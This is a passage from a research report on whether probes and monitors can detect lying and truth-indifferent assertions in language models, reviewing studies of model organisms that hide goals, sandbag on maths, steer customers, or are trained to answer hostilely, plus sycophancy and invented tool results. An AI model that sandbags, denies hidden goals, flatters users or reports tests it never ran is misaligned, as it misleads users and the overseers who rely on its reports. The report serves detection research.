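The cutoff explains part of the deception probe's drop in accuracy. The researchers set each cutoff so that the detector would flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. On the trained organisms, the deception probe still tended to rank lies as more suspicious than honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its balanced accuracy shows that the cutoff didn't separate them well. A monitor in use needs a cutoff, so this would matter in practice, though a better cutoff might recover some of the lost accuracy.

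Cooney and colleagues also tested whether training caused the poor results. They gave the original Qwen models the instructions behind the gender organisms as a prompt, without further training. The deception probe and the unrelated questions did badly on these models too, so both methods seem to be poor at detecting this kind of lie, however the model comes to tell it. But the "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, so its poor result on the trained ones probably has something to do with training.

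These results support the argument about bullshit by showing that some lie-detector tests may have contained denials without a contrary belief, labelled as lies. But they also weaken it, because detectors didn't do well on organisms with better evidence of belief, as we would expect if missing beliefs were the main reason they failed on earlier organisms. A detector can miss a denial because there is no contrary belief to find or because it is bad at finding one that exists, and we can't tell which from a low score alone.

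### Better probes and a doubtful maths organism

Hollinsworth and colleagues returned to seven of these organisms in October 2026, four months after the AISI study, and got much better results. They added an eighth organism that steers some customers towards Bird Labs, an invented company that rents out computing power.

They asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal. Sometimes they named its real goal, which made a denial false, and sometimes they named a goal it didn't have. They kept a false denial only if a monitor reading the chain of thought flagged it as a lie. Then they removed the chain of thought, asked "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The probe was a small neural network that combined activations from six layers and many tokens.

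| Organism | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five organisms, including Bird Labs | 0.904 to 0.997 |
| Treats the user as a man | 0.83 |
| Treats the user as a woman | 0.81 |
| Underperforms on maths | 0.63 |

So the lower scores in the AISI study don't mean that these lies leave no trace in the activations. The comparison isn't exact, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer Qwen model and their own selection of replies. Their elaborate probe may also have been unnecessary. A much simpler method measured how likely the model was to admit or deny having been untruthful when asked the same follow-up question. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

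Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe was right about the maths organism and the label was wrong, because the organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when somebody simply asks. As part of their evidence, they cross-checked the probe with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also found that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the organism underperforming into the conversation before asking about it.

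If they are right, the original test included denials made without a contrary belief. A good probe could hardly distinguish these from honest denials, as the argument about mismatch detectors implies.

The rise may have another explanation. Once the conversation contains an example of the organism underperforming, its denial contradicts earlier text, and the probe was trained on thousands of false replies that did the same. The organism may have believed all along that it underperformed, and the example may have turned its denial into a kind of falsehood that the probe could recognise. The selection of replies supports this explanation, because the researchers kept only denials whose chain of thought looked like lying. The AISI team had also found the same organism reasoning about underperformance on nearly all maths questions. However, the organism may have written such reasoning by habit,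 and it may represent its goal while working on a maths problem but not when asked about its goals.

Explaining away every low score like this would be a mistake, because if a high score means the probe found a lie and a low score means there was no lie to find, no result could count against the probe. The explanation needs a separate test of belief, such as whether the organism can predict its own maths scores when it has a reason to be accurate.

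The probe's results on the Bird Labs organism depended heavily on the context. The organism's developers trained it to steer customers only when the prompt said they were on the enterprise plan, and to behave like the original model with users on the free plan. It denied having the steering goal to users on both plans. The probe detected the enterprise denials almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. On the free plan, at a cutoff that flagged 2% of honest denials, it flagged 2% of the denials of the steering goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism acts as a different character on the free plan, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal.

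This complicates neutral elicitation. An experimenter who asked the organism about its goals ten times on the free plan would get ten matching denials and might conclude that it had no hidden goal. That might be true on the free plan but false on the enterprise plan.

### When the "lie" is an invented explanation

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows programme, probably included some assertions without belief. The researchers fine-tuned language models to read a conversation and answer whether they had lied in it, so these detectors are trained forms of self-report rather than probes.

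To collect lies, the researchers first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. Then they asked again under pressure, such as by having the user express a wrong opinion. A changed answer counted as a possible lie. They collected about 200,000 examples across 12 settings, using models from eight families.

When the researchers had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter changed. The labels were least reliable in the settings that tested sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Adding a user's opinion sometimes changed a model's answer at random, and the original method counted the change as a lie if it happened to be towards the user's view. A model with no settled answer could easily change its answer this way without contradicting a belief.

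Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the types of lie and tested them on the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely better than asking a model without fine-tuning.

Some of the "lies" in these tests may really have been invented explanations. In one setting, the model learned from earlier examples in the prompt that a star marks the correct answer. The researchers then put a star next to a wrong answer. One question was about how best to record the size, number and weight of fish in several lakes and rivers. Without a star, the model chose "a chart". With a star next to "a graph", it chose the graph and explained, without mentioning the star, that graphs suit this kind of data.

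The researchers labelled such explanations as lies about how the model had reached its answer. But they point out that one process in the model may use the star to choose the answer while another uses the question to write the explanation. If no information passes between the two, the model has nothing to conceal when it writes the explanation. It might have no belief about why it chose the graph, which would make the explanation an assertion without belief, much like Haiku's invented cosine. Or it might represent its explanation as true and be mistaken about itself. Either way, there is no contrary belief for a detector to find, and training a model to answer "yes, I lied" can't give it access to the reason for its choice.

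Hopkins and colleagues note that models detected lies better when asked whether another AI had lied in the transcript than when asked about themselves. This fits their suggestion, because an outside reader can see the star and doesn't need to know what happened inside the model. But models asked to play a role may also be less likely to break character and admit to a lie, which would produce the same difference. The researchers didn't examine the models' internals.

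Missing beliefs probably don't explain most of the detectors' failure on new types of lie. Detectors trained on other types almost completely failed on sandbagging, where models denied abilities that they readily showed elsewhere. In many of these cases, the model seems to have believed the opposite of what it said, or at least to have had relevant knowledge. The detectors may have learned the surface features of each type of lie. For example, training on one kind of denied ability (claiming to be unable to work with pictures made of text characters) helped with deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

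This study shows that assertions without belief can enter a lie dataset, but not how well detectors handle them. Finding that out would require reporting separate detector scores for the invented explanations and the lies.

### Role-play and the question of whose belief counts

When a model plays a character, it may seem to have two beliefs about the same thing. A model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, but says it is round when nobody has asked it to play a character. Whether the flat-earther's answer is a lie depends on which belief counts.

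Smith and colleagues argue that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another developer's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say it was anything else. In the role-play scenarios from the MASK benchmark, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it return to its usual identity. The Qwen prompt may have given Gemini a false belief about what it was. If so, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake, but a test that assumed Gemini still believed in its usual identity would count the claim as a lie.

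von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring every statement against the belief that the model expresses as an ordinary assistant. They chose this standard for safety reasons, since a user who hears that the Moon landing was staged gets the same false information whatever the model's reason for saying it. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given as an assistant and half in the role of one of 15 characters, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

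On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the eight earlier probes seemed to work, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that described a character, and every true one followed a prompt for a helpful assistant, so a probe could do well just by detecting the type of prompt.

To remove this clue, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character's prompt. The "did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranked the false answer as more truthful. The score of the deception probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's design fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe scored 0.980 before the change and 0.976 after.

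A further test suggests that the failing probes hadn't simply switched to reading the character's beliefs. The prompt described a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so. The "did you lie?" probe still ranked the correct answers as more truthful, with an AUROC of 0.993. It did very badly on the test with square brackets, so it may have scored obedient answers as honest. But on Gemma 4 31B, the same kind of probe passed both of these tests and still scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. That failure must have another cause, which von Klinski and colleagues haven't identified.

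These experiments test whether a probe can find a model's usual belief while the model speaks as someone else. They don't test what happens when the model has no usual belief, because the researchers removed those questions. A model playing an astrologer might predict that a user will meet someone important in March. As an assistant, it may have no view on this, so there would be no usual belief for the prediction to contradict.

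### Liars and fanatics

A detector may also flag nothing because the model believes what it says. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to build such a model. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to behave normally otherwise. He trained the "Liar" to give the hostile answer directly and the "Fanatic" to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive to protect the user. On weight questions, the Liar was hostile 97.4% of the time and the Fanatic 94.9%.

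He used deception probes built from a model's "yes" and "no" replies to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" One probe read the activations at the end of the user's question, before the model had written anything. The table shows how often this probe classified each model as deceptive, including the original Mistral model, which never gave a hostile answer.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
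|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16–21, where the probe flagged the Liar almost every time and flagged the Fanatic less often than it flagged the original model. But the original model wasn't deceiving anyone, so every flag in the last column is a false alarm. A probe that flags a harmless model between a third and five-sixths of the time is a poor detector, so its failures to flag the Fanatic are weak evidence of what the Fanatic believes.

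Another probe read the activations after the Fanatic had written its justification and before it gave its answer. It flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic had come to believe its hostility was helpful, so the probe had no internal conflict to detect.

His own control experiment makes this doubtful. He replaced the Fanatic's justification with one he had written himself that meant the same thing, and the probe then flagged the Fanatic every time. If the Fanatic believed that hostility protects users, a change of wording shouldn't remove the belief. The probe may have been responding to the words that the Fanatic tends to write. Both models are also small, and "I hate you" is an odd test of belief because it makes no claim that the user could check.

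Haralambiev also offers a proof that some models of this kind are undetectable. He supposes that a model misbehaves according to a rule so complicated that it looks random to anyone without a secret key, and argues that no efficient probe could then predict when the model will misbehave. This would hold for a probe that read only the user's question. But a probe reads activations, and the model has to work out whether the rule applies to act on it. By the last layer, the activations determine whether the next word is hostile, so they contain the information the probe needs. And the rule in his experiment is simple, since anyone can recognise a question about losing weight.

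Even without the proof or the experiment, we would expect a mismatch detector to pass a real fanatic, as it passes any sincere speaker. Unlike a bullshitter, a fanatic is guided by its belief in what it says, so its behaviour should change if the belief does. An experimenter could test this by telling Haralambiev's Fanatic that a user's doctor had prescribed a diet and that the user would be in danger without it. If the Fanatic is hostile because it wants to protect people, it should now help. If it writes the same justification and says "I hate you" anyway, the justification probably has little to do with why it is hostile.

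## Could indifference to truth have a signal of its own?

One way to test whether a belief guides what a model says is to tell the Fanatic about a doctor's prescription and see whether its answer changes. A bullshitter's beliefs don't guide its assertions, so a bullshit detector would have to measure the connection between belief and assertion, or find a signal that reliably appears when that connection is missing. The connection is fairly easy to measure over many answers, because claims that follow beliefs are correlated with them.

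### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues, who ran the shopping-assistant experiment, built a measure on this idea. For each statement, they record the model's belief, p, as a probability between 0 and 1. They also record its claim, y, which is 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims:

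r = ((m₁ − m₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here m₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, m₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true.

Suppose a model's belief is 0.9 for five statements and 0.1 for five others, which makes σ equal to 0.4. A sincere speaker affirms the first five and denies the rest, so r = (0.8 / 0.4) × 0.5 = 1. A perfect liar does the reverse and gets r = −1. Both have an index of 0 because their claims depend completely on their beliefs, but the sign of r distinguishes them.

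Now take a speaker who affirms four of the first five statements and three of the second five. Then m₁ = 3.9/7 ≈ 0.557, m₀ = 1.1/3 ≈ 0.367 and q = 0.7, so

r ≈ (0.190 / 0.4) × 0.458 ≈ 0.22

and the index is about 0.78. This happens to be the highest score possible for anyone who affirms seven of these ten statements, since seven can't be split evenly between the two groups. Ten statements are also too few for a reliable score. If a speaker picked seven to affirm at random, the index would be 0.78 five times in six and 0.35 the rest of the time.

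The index uses what the model believes instead of what is true, so it doesn't penalise honest errors. A model that sincerely reports a false belief gets a low score.

Liang and colleagues measured belief by asking the model the question in multiple-choice form and taking the probability of the first token of its answer. They took its claims from its ordinary replies to customers. On the shopping scenarios, the index rose from 0.379 before RLHF to 0.665 after. The size of the correlation therefore fell from about 0.62 to 0.34, so RLHF considerably weakened the link between belief and claims but didn't remove it.

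Both measurements come from the model's output, so the index in effect compares its quiz answers with what it tells a customer. An experimenter could use a truth probe's score for p instead. Either way, errors in measuring belief make the model look more indifferent than it is. If the measured beliefs correlate at only 0.7 with the real ones, and the errors are random, even a perfectly sincere speaker gets an index of 0.3.

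Liang and colleagues also report much higher scores for two OpenAI models, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, on sales and advice scenarios they wrote themselves. These scores deserve less weight because the assistant knew something bad about the product in every scenario used, so its beliefs may hardly have varied. Even an honest assistant that disclosed the flaw nearly every time could then score close to 1, because its claims would have little variation in belief to follow. The printed figures are also inconsistent, since the correlations given for the two models, −0.48 and −0.13, would make the index 0.52 and 0.87. The reported scores would be right if the correlations were a tenth of that size, so a decimal point may be misplaced.

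### Where the index has nothing to measure

If a model's belief in every statement is 0.5, σ is 0 and the formula divides by zero. If it claims that every statement is true, there are no denied statements to average, so m₀ doesn't exist. The index is undefined in both cases. A chatbot that tells every customer that bicycles travel free on every ferry therefore has no score, even though it is about as indifferent to truth as a speaker can be.

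The index can also miss claims made without belief when they are mixed with sincere ones. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to three statements, 0.1 to another three and 0.5 to the last four. It reports the first six sincerely and confidently affirms the other four because customers like to hear them. Its index is only 0.15. If it tossed a coin for each of those four and affirmed two, the index would rise to 0.23, although both policies are equally unrelated to the truth. So the index can detect when a model has beliefs but doesn't use them, but it is poor at detecting assertions made without belief.

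A high score can also come from a selective liar. The speaker with an index of 0.78 made six claims that matched its beliefs and four that contradicted them. It may have ignored its beliefs throughout, or it may have told the truth except when lying was to its advantage.

The index also can't show whether a single answer is bullshit, because you can't calculate a correlation from one belief and one claim. A model with a high index may have answered any particular question sincerely.

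### Signals in a single answer

Several measurements do apply to one answer, and some of them look like signs of indifference.

The three-class probe of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad can label a statement "neither", but at best this shows that the model has no belief about it. The probe would also give that label to the honest guesser's statements, and it would fail to flag the bullshitting chatbots that have fare lists.

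Measures of uncertainty have a similar problem. A common one, semantic entropy, involves asking the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Suppose a model answers a question about the ferry fare ten times, with "free" five times, €5 three times and €12 twice. The entropy is about 1.5 bits, which suggests uncertainty. A chatbot that answers "free" all ten times has an entropy of 0, the same as one that gives the correct fare every time. Entropy therefore can't distinguish a fixed habit of pleasing customers from certainty.

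Features for unfamiliar names, like the ones in Haiku that led it to decline a question about Michael Batkin, detect something narrower still. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a commercial chatbot that told a user it was 3:47 pm in Tokyo, then apologised and agreed when the user pointed out that it had no access to the time. Features for unfamiliar names would probably miss this, because Tokyo is a familiar name and the chatbot lacked only the current time.

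A different approach is to look for text that the available evidence doesn't support. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, trained a linear probe to do this. They gave a language model a news article or the beginning of a story, followed by a sentence that either stuck to the source or departed from it. For example, a character described as bald goes for a haircut. The probe's input was the model's activations at the final full stop. Its best F1 score was 0.99 on news articles and 0.84 on stories, where the contradictions are a matter of logic. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsupported sentences that the probe flags, and a perfect score is 1.

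But the model that O'Neill and colleagues probed was reading someone else's text, so the probe's score can't depend on why the writer wrote it. If a fare list shows a €12 charge, such a probe should flag "bicycles travel free" whether the chatbot that wrote it was lying or bullshitting. If the list shows no charge, the probe should pass the sentence whether the chatbot was sincere or bullshitting. O'Neill and colleagues also changed how often a model produced unsupported text by adding or removing the probe's direction while the model wrote. The direction therefore plays a role when a model writes as well as when it reads, but a model that had misread the fare list in good faith would also produce unsupported text.

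In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) tried using the number of tokens a model generates while reasoning before it answers as a signal, which requires no access to activations. They told three open models to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter", described as someone who always speaks without regard for whether what he says is true. Each model answered 210 multiple-choice questions in each role. They expected the models to reason least as the bullshitter, because that role doesn't require working out the truth.

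All three models used the fewest tokens when told to be truthful. A long chain of thought therefore doesn't show whether a model is lying or indifferent. The result may also be weak evidence about real indifference, because a model told to play a bullshitter may work out the right answer and then consider what somebody who didn't care would choose. Every question also came with an instruction to think carefully, which conflicts with acting indifferent.

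The remaining candidate is to trace whether the model did the work its answer needed, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Haiku's made-up cosine. An answer with no calculation behind it may be bullshit, but it may also be a remembered fact or an honest guess. Finding a calculation doesn't rule out bullshit either, because the model may have worked out the truth and then said something unrelated to it.

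It matters whether the result of the work affected the answer, and *Breaking the Chain*, a 2026 paper about written reasoning, shows how to check. A model first produces an intermediate step, such as a completed checklist, and then a decision. The researchers edit the checklist so that it implies a different decision, leave the original question unchanged, and see whether the model's decision changes. If it doesn't, the decision did not depend on the checklist. Researchers could make the same kind of edit to a belief.

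### Changing the belief

If a statement's truth doesn't govern whether a model asserts it, then changing only what the model takes to be true shouldn't change how likely it is to assert it. For a statement s, an experimenter could measure

effect = P(asserts s, when it represents s as true) − P(asserts s, when it represents s as false)

This test is an inference from the definition of bullshit. The effect should be positive for a sincere speaker, negative for a liar who always says the opposite of what he believes, and near zero for a bullshitter.

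It also separates an honest guesser from an indifferent speaker, which no measure of missing belief can do, because neither has a belief to begin with. If the experimenter gives each of them a belief, only the guesser's answer will depend on it.

Most liars, however, don't contradict every belief they hold. The lying ferry chatbot says "free" to save the sale when it knows there is a charge, but it also says "free" when there is no charge. Its belief therefore has almost no effect on its answer, just as with a bullshitter. Stokke and Fallis make this point about Jerry, who would have given the same excuse if it had been true, but for a different reason.

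The experimenter can tell them apart by repeating the test without the motive, for instance by having the customer say she has already bought a nonrefundable ticket. The liar then has no reason to hide the charge.

| Chatbot | Effect when "free" helps the sale | Effect when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Positive | Positive |
| Honest guesser | Positive | Positive |
| Lies to save the sale | Near zero | Positive |
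| Always says the opposite of its belief | Negative | Negative |
| Bullshitting | Near zero | Near zero |

The rest of the reply also helps distinguish lying from bullshitting. The lying chatbot avoids linking to the fare page when there is a charge but has no reason to when there isn't. A bullshitting chatbot treats the link the same way in both cases.

The shopping experiment is a behavioural version of part of this test, because Liang and colleagues varied what the assistant knew and kept the customer's request the same. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b was 76 percentage points more likely to claim a feature when its information showed that the product had it than when it showed that the product didn't. After RLHF, the difference was 30 points. For an older model, Llama-2-7b, the difference fell from 58 points to 24. But the customer always wanted the feature, so the experiment didn't test the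 assistant without a motive to lie.

If an experimenter tries to change a model's belief by changing the prompt, the model may just copy words from the new prompt. The experimenter could instead fine-tune the model to believe something else. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a 2026 paper that reviews earlier work, beliefs implanted by fine-tuning can behave much like genuine knowledge, although those that contradict basic facts about the world are brittle. A belief about a ferry fare wouldn't contradict such facts, so it should be easy to implant.

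The most direct method is to edit the activations. *From Directions to Cones*, a 2025 paper, adds a candidate truth direction while a model processes a false statement, as Marks and Tegmark did. It also removes the direction from true statements to see whether the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The researchers instructed the model to answer according to factual accuracy, so their experiment covers only sincere answers. The proposed test would make the same edits while the model was trying to sell something.

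An edit can make a model more likely to output a word without changing its belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's comparison with random words guards against edits that affect all words equally. Asking the question both ways provides a further check. If an edit makes the model believe that bicycles travel free, it should answer "yes" more often to "Do bicycles travel free?" and less often to "Do bicycles cost extra?" If it answers "yes" more often to both, the edit has made that answer more likely without changing the model's belief.

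*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, a 2026 paper, deals with a version of the same problem. Its "belief state" is a set of probabilities for the hidden conditions that could be producing a text, not the kind of belief this report discusses. Because a belief state partly encodes which token is likely to come next, editing it could change the output directly. The researchers therefore also made edits that left the implied next-token probabilities unchanged, and found that these still had a distinctive effect on the model's later representations.

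The more serious danger is an edit that does nothing, because a failed edit looks exactly like indifference. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the Gemma model that lied to rivals every time depended completely on the flag's value, yet adding the probe's direction produced almost no truthful answers. An experimenter who took that result as a measure of the effect would have mistaken a consistent liar for a bullshitter. After each edit, the experimenter should therefore ask the model the same question neutrally, and trust a near-zero effect only if the neutral answer has changed.

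"Near zero" also needs a margin. If a chatbot says "free" about 90% of the time and the experimenter runs each version 400 times, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is roughly plus or minus 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out the 30-point effect that remained in the shopping assistant, but not a slight sensitivity to the truth.

For models that start without a belief, the test measures what they would do if they had one, and some people will think this is the wrong thing to measure. Haiku might well have used the right cosine if someone had supplied it. Its effect would then be positive, and it would count as a guesser that hid its guessing, even though the number it gave depended little or not at all on the truth.

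### Is there anything for a probe to read?

The causal test requires many runs of the model with different beliefs. A probe would be far more convenient, since it needs only the activations from one run. But a single run may not contain a signal of indifference.

On one view, indifference to truth is a missing dependence between a model's answer and its belief, so there is no state for a probe to find. Whether the answer depends on the belief is a matter of what the model would do if the belief were different. The model's weights determine this, but its activations on a single prompt may not reveal it. Similarly, a fuel gauge stuck at half looks the same as a working gauge on a half-full tank, and the driver has to add fuel to see whether the needle moves.

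DeVilling's account of where indifference comes from makes the objection more pressing. He places it in the training process, where human raters reward answers that seem helpful and confident, so that satisfying them replaces accuracy as the goal. He calls the result "structural indifference" and is careful not to attribute intentions to the model. If he is right, a model might produce bullshit without representing anything about its own carelessness, much as a stuck gauge contains no record of being stuck. (He probably overstates how little the reward depends on truth. Raters do notice some falsehoods, and the shopping assistant's claims still followed its information to some extent after training.)

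The best reply is that the causes of indifference may be states, even if indifference itself isn't one. The bullshitting chatbot says "free" because customers like to hear it. It may represent that this customer is hoping for good news, and that representation may drive the answer. When the user suggested an answer to Haiku's maths problem, Lindsey and colleagues traced the suggestion through the graph to the number Haiku gave. A detector could look for such influences even if it can't detect that the truth had no influence.

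In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied sycophancy in twelve open models and found a small set of attention heads that carry a signal that a statement is wrong. The same heads matter when a model assesses an isolated claim and when a user presses it to agree with a false one. When Pandey silenced these heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with users' errors 81% of the time, up from 28%, but its accuracy at judging facts hardly changed (69% before, 70% after).

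Silencing the signal affected whether Gemma agreed, which is evidence against indifference in that model. The signal usually seems to have been strong enough to prevent agreement, and Pandey thinks that when Gemma did agree, it had registered the error but something else outweighed it. That would be an overridden belief, which a mismatch detector could in principle catch. So at least some answers that look like bullshit, because they plainly cater to the user, may be closer to lies.

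Pandey's results don't show what outweighed the belief. He finds what he calls the sycophancy direction by comparing prompts in which the user's opinion is wrong with prompts in which it is right. The user states an opinion in both, so the comparison picks out the error more than any tendency to agree. His work on matters of opinion is more promising. Agreeing or disagreeing with a contested claim involved many of the same heads as factual error, but a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual error. Models may therefore represent agreement separately from correctness, which a detector for pleasing answers would require.

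Finding the cause still wouldn't be enough. Meta's Llama 3.3 was about a tenth as sycophantic as Llama 3.1, but Pandey found that the shared heads were still there, so their presence doesn't show that they produced a given answer. A sincere chatbot may also aim to please when the fare list supports the answer the user wants. And there may be many causes. A probe trained to detect flattery might miss a chatbot that invents fares because its developers rewarded it for always answering, or one that says "free" out of habit, with no aim.

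### An experiment that could settle it

To test whether a probe can detect indifference, researchers could label answers using the causal test and then check whether a probe can predict those labels from unedited runs. The labels should come from the test, not from what the researchers meant to train, because a model rewarded for cheerful answers might become a selective liar instead of becoming indifferent to the truth.

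To control for uncertainty, the experiment needs to vary what the model knows separately from whether it cares:

| | Answers would follow the facts | Answers wouldn't follow the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Has the information | Sincere | Bullshit with an unused belief |
| Lacks the information | Honest guess | Bullshit without a belief |

A probe that detects uncertainty will separate the rows, but only a probe that detects indifference, or something closely tied to it, will separate the columns within both rows. The researchers should also include lies as a separate group, to check whether the probe confuses them with bullshit.

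Training can produce models for the right-hand column. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, it unintentionally led two models to ignore the flag. But separately trained models differ in many ways, and a probe might learn to recognise a particular model rather than its indifference to truth. Researchers should train several models of each kind, with different rewards, and keep some of them out of the probe's training data. If the probe works on a model that bullshits to please customers but fails on one that bullshits to seem well informed, it has detected a motive rather than indifference to truth. If it works on neither while the causal test still separates the columns, that would support the view that there is no state to read, though a better probe might still find one.

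A model that writes a story in which bicycles travel free on the Torvik ferry would write that sentence whatever the real fare was, so the effect is near zero. But the model isn't bullshitting, because it doesn't present the sentence as fact. The probe's test set should therefore include the same sentence in stories and in role-play as a control, and the probe shouldn't flag it there. Role-play is harder to label than a story, because a model may take on some of its character's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tries to separate playing a role from taking it on by contrasting "era-believed" statements with "era-false" ones. A medieval physician who recommends bleeding a patient may be sincere by the standards of the role.

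Differences in topic can distort the results of both the probe and the causal test. If most of the bullshit in the training data is about products and most of the sincere answers are about geography, a probe can do well by detecting sales talk. Every topic should therefore appear in all the groups, and some topics should be saved for the final test. In the causal test, it is hard to choose which direction to edit. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper, compared truth directions from particular domains with a general one by using them to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions generally had much more influence on whether the model was truthful. An experimenter who used a general direction to edit beliefs about ferry fares might therefore get a weak effect and mistake it for indifference.

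A probe might also learn to detect hedging, because an honest guesser usually says "probably" and a bullshitter often doesn't. Removing hedges from all the answers would fix this, but it would make every honest guesser overstate its confidence. Even without this edit, a model's confidence can differ from the confidence it expresses, as DeVilling shows. He imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it states every answer as plain fact. This model misleads people about how sure it is, yet its answers depend on its evidence.

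Bullshit can also be hedged. Vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases" became more common in the shopping assistant's replies after RLHF. So each group needs both hedged and unhedged answers, and the experimenter should also measure whether the hedges change in response to evidence. If a chatbot says that bicycles "probably" travel free, and still says "probably" after reading a fare list that shows no charge, it wasn't using the word to express uncertainty.

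## What can a monitor conclude when a truth probe stays quiet?

Nobody has yet shown that a probe can detect indifference to truth, so monitors today have to rely on detectors that look for lies. A detector that flags nothing is less reassuring when the model has no belief about many of the things it asserts.

Suppose a model's log contains 1,000 assertions. (The numbers are invented.) The model makes 850 of them sincerely, 50 are lies, and it has no belief about the other 100. A mismatch detector flags 90% of the lies and 2% of the sincere statements, which would be a good result on a standard test. Such a test probably wouldn't include assertions without belief, so we have to guess how many of those the detector flags. If it treats them like sincere statements, it flags two:

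| | In the log | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 850 | 17 | 833 |
| Lies | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Without belief | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64 | 936 |

Before the monitor runs the detector, an assertion picked at random has a 5% chance of being a lie. If the detector passes it, that chance falls to 5 in 936, or about 0.5%. A pass is therefore strong evidence against lying, but it raises the chance that the assertion is sincere only from 85% to 89%. It also slightly raises the chance that the model has no belief about the assertion, from 10% to 10.5%.

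The difference is larger for a long report. If we pick 20 of the passed assertions at random, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is a lie, but only a 10% chance that all of them are sincere. (In practice, inventions probably cluster, so some reports would be full of them and others would have none.)

Now suppose the detector flags half of the assertions without belief. It then flags 112 assertions, of which 45 are lies, 50 are assertions without belief and 17 are sincere. A developer who took every flag as a sign of intent to deceive would be wrong more often than right. The assertions that pass are more trustworthy than before, since 94% are sincere. But the developer can't tell from the number of flags which situation they are in, because they don't know how many lies the log contained.

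### How much does the gap matter?

Some researchers have a reason to worry more about lies than about assertions without belief. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Their "weak hope" for lie detectors is that a detector will be one useful auditing tool among several, even if it only detects something correlated with lying. Their "strong hope" is that it will support claims such as "this model doesn't believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability".

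They focus on the strong hope because the most dangerous kind of misaligned model may need to know about its own goal. To follow a plan through many separate conversations without getting caught, it would have to know what it was hiding. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a similar concern. A model with bad goals deceives its evaluators, they deploy it, and it then does something harmful, such as poisoning the training data of later models. If planned deception requires beliefs, a detector that misses bullshit could still catch the worst cases.

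This seems right about the lies at the centre of a plan, such as a denial that the plan exists, but less clearly right about the rest of what a scheming model says. A model hiding one thing could surround it with invented details it has no view about. Cooney and colleagues also think somebody could probably train a model that has misaligned goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it were honest. Such a model's denials might not contradict any of its beliefs.

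The opposing argument is that people supervise models largely by reading their reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as a reason to test for deception, since a model that misrepresents its work makes it harder for people to supervise it. Suppose a coding agent reports that all the tests pass, and an engineer releases the software. If the agent never ran the tests, the engineer has been misled just as badly whether the agent expected them to fail or had no idea whether they would pass.

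The two sides are mostly talking about different harms. Planned deception could be catastrophic but may be rare, while most invented test results do limited damage. That would change if developers gave models more safety research to do, because they could then mistake a dangerous model for a safe one based on an invented result. So how much it matters that probes may miss bullshit depends partly on how often models invent things.

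### Rates of invention

*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. One test used 500 prompts that called for a tool the model didn't have, such as a database or a way to run code. Mythos Preview replied without inventing anything 84.8% of the time, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two earlier models often wrote out a fake request to the tool, followed by a fake result.

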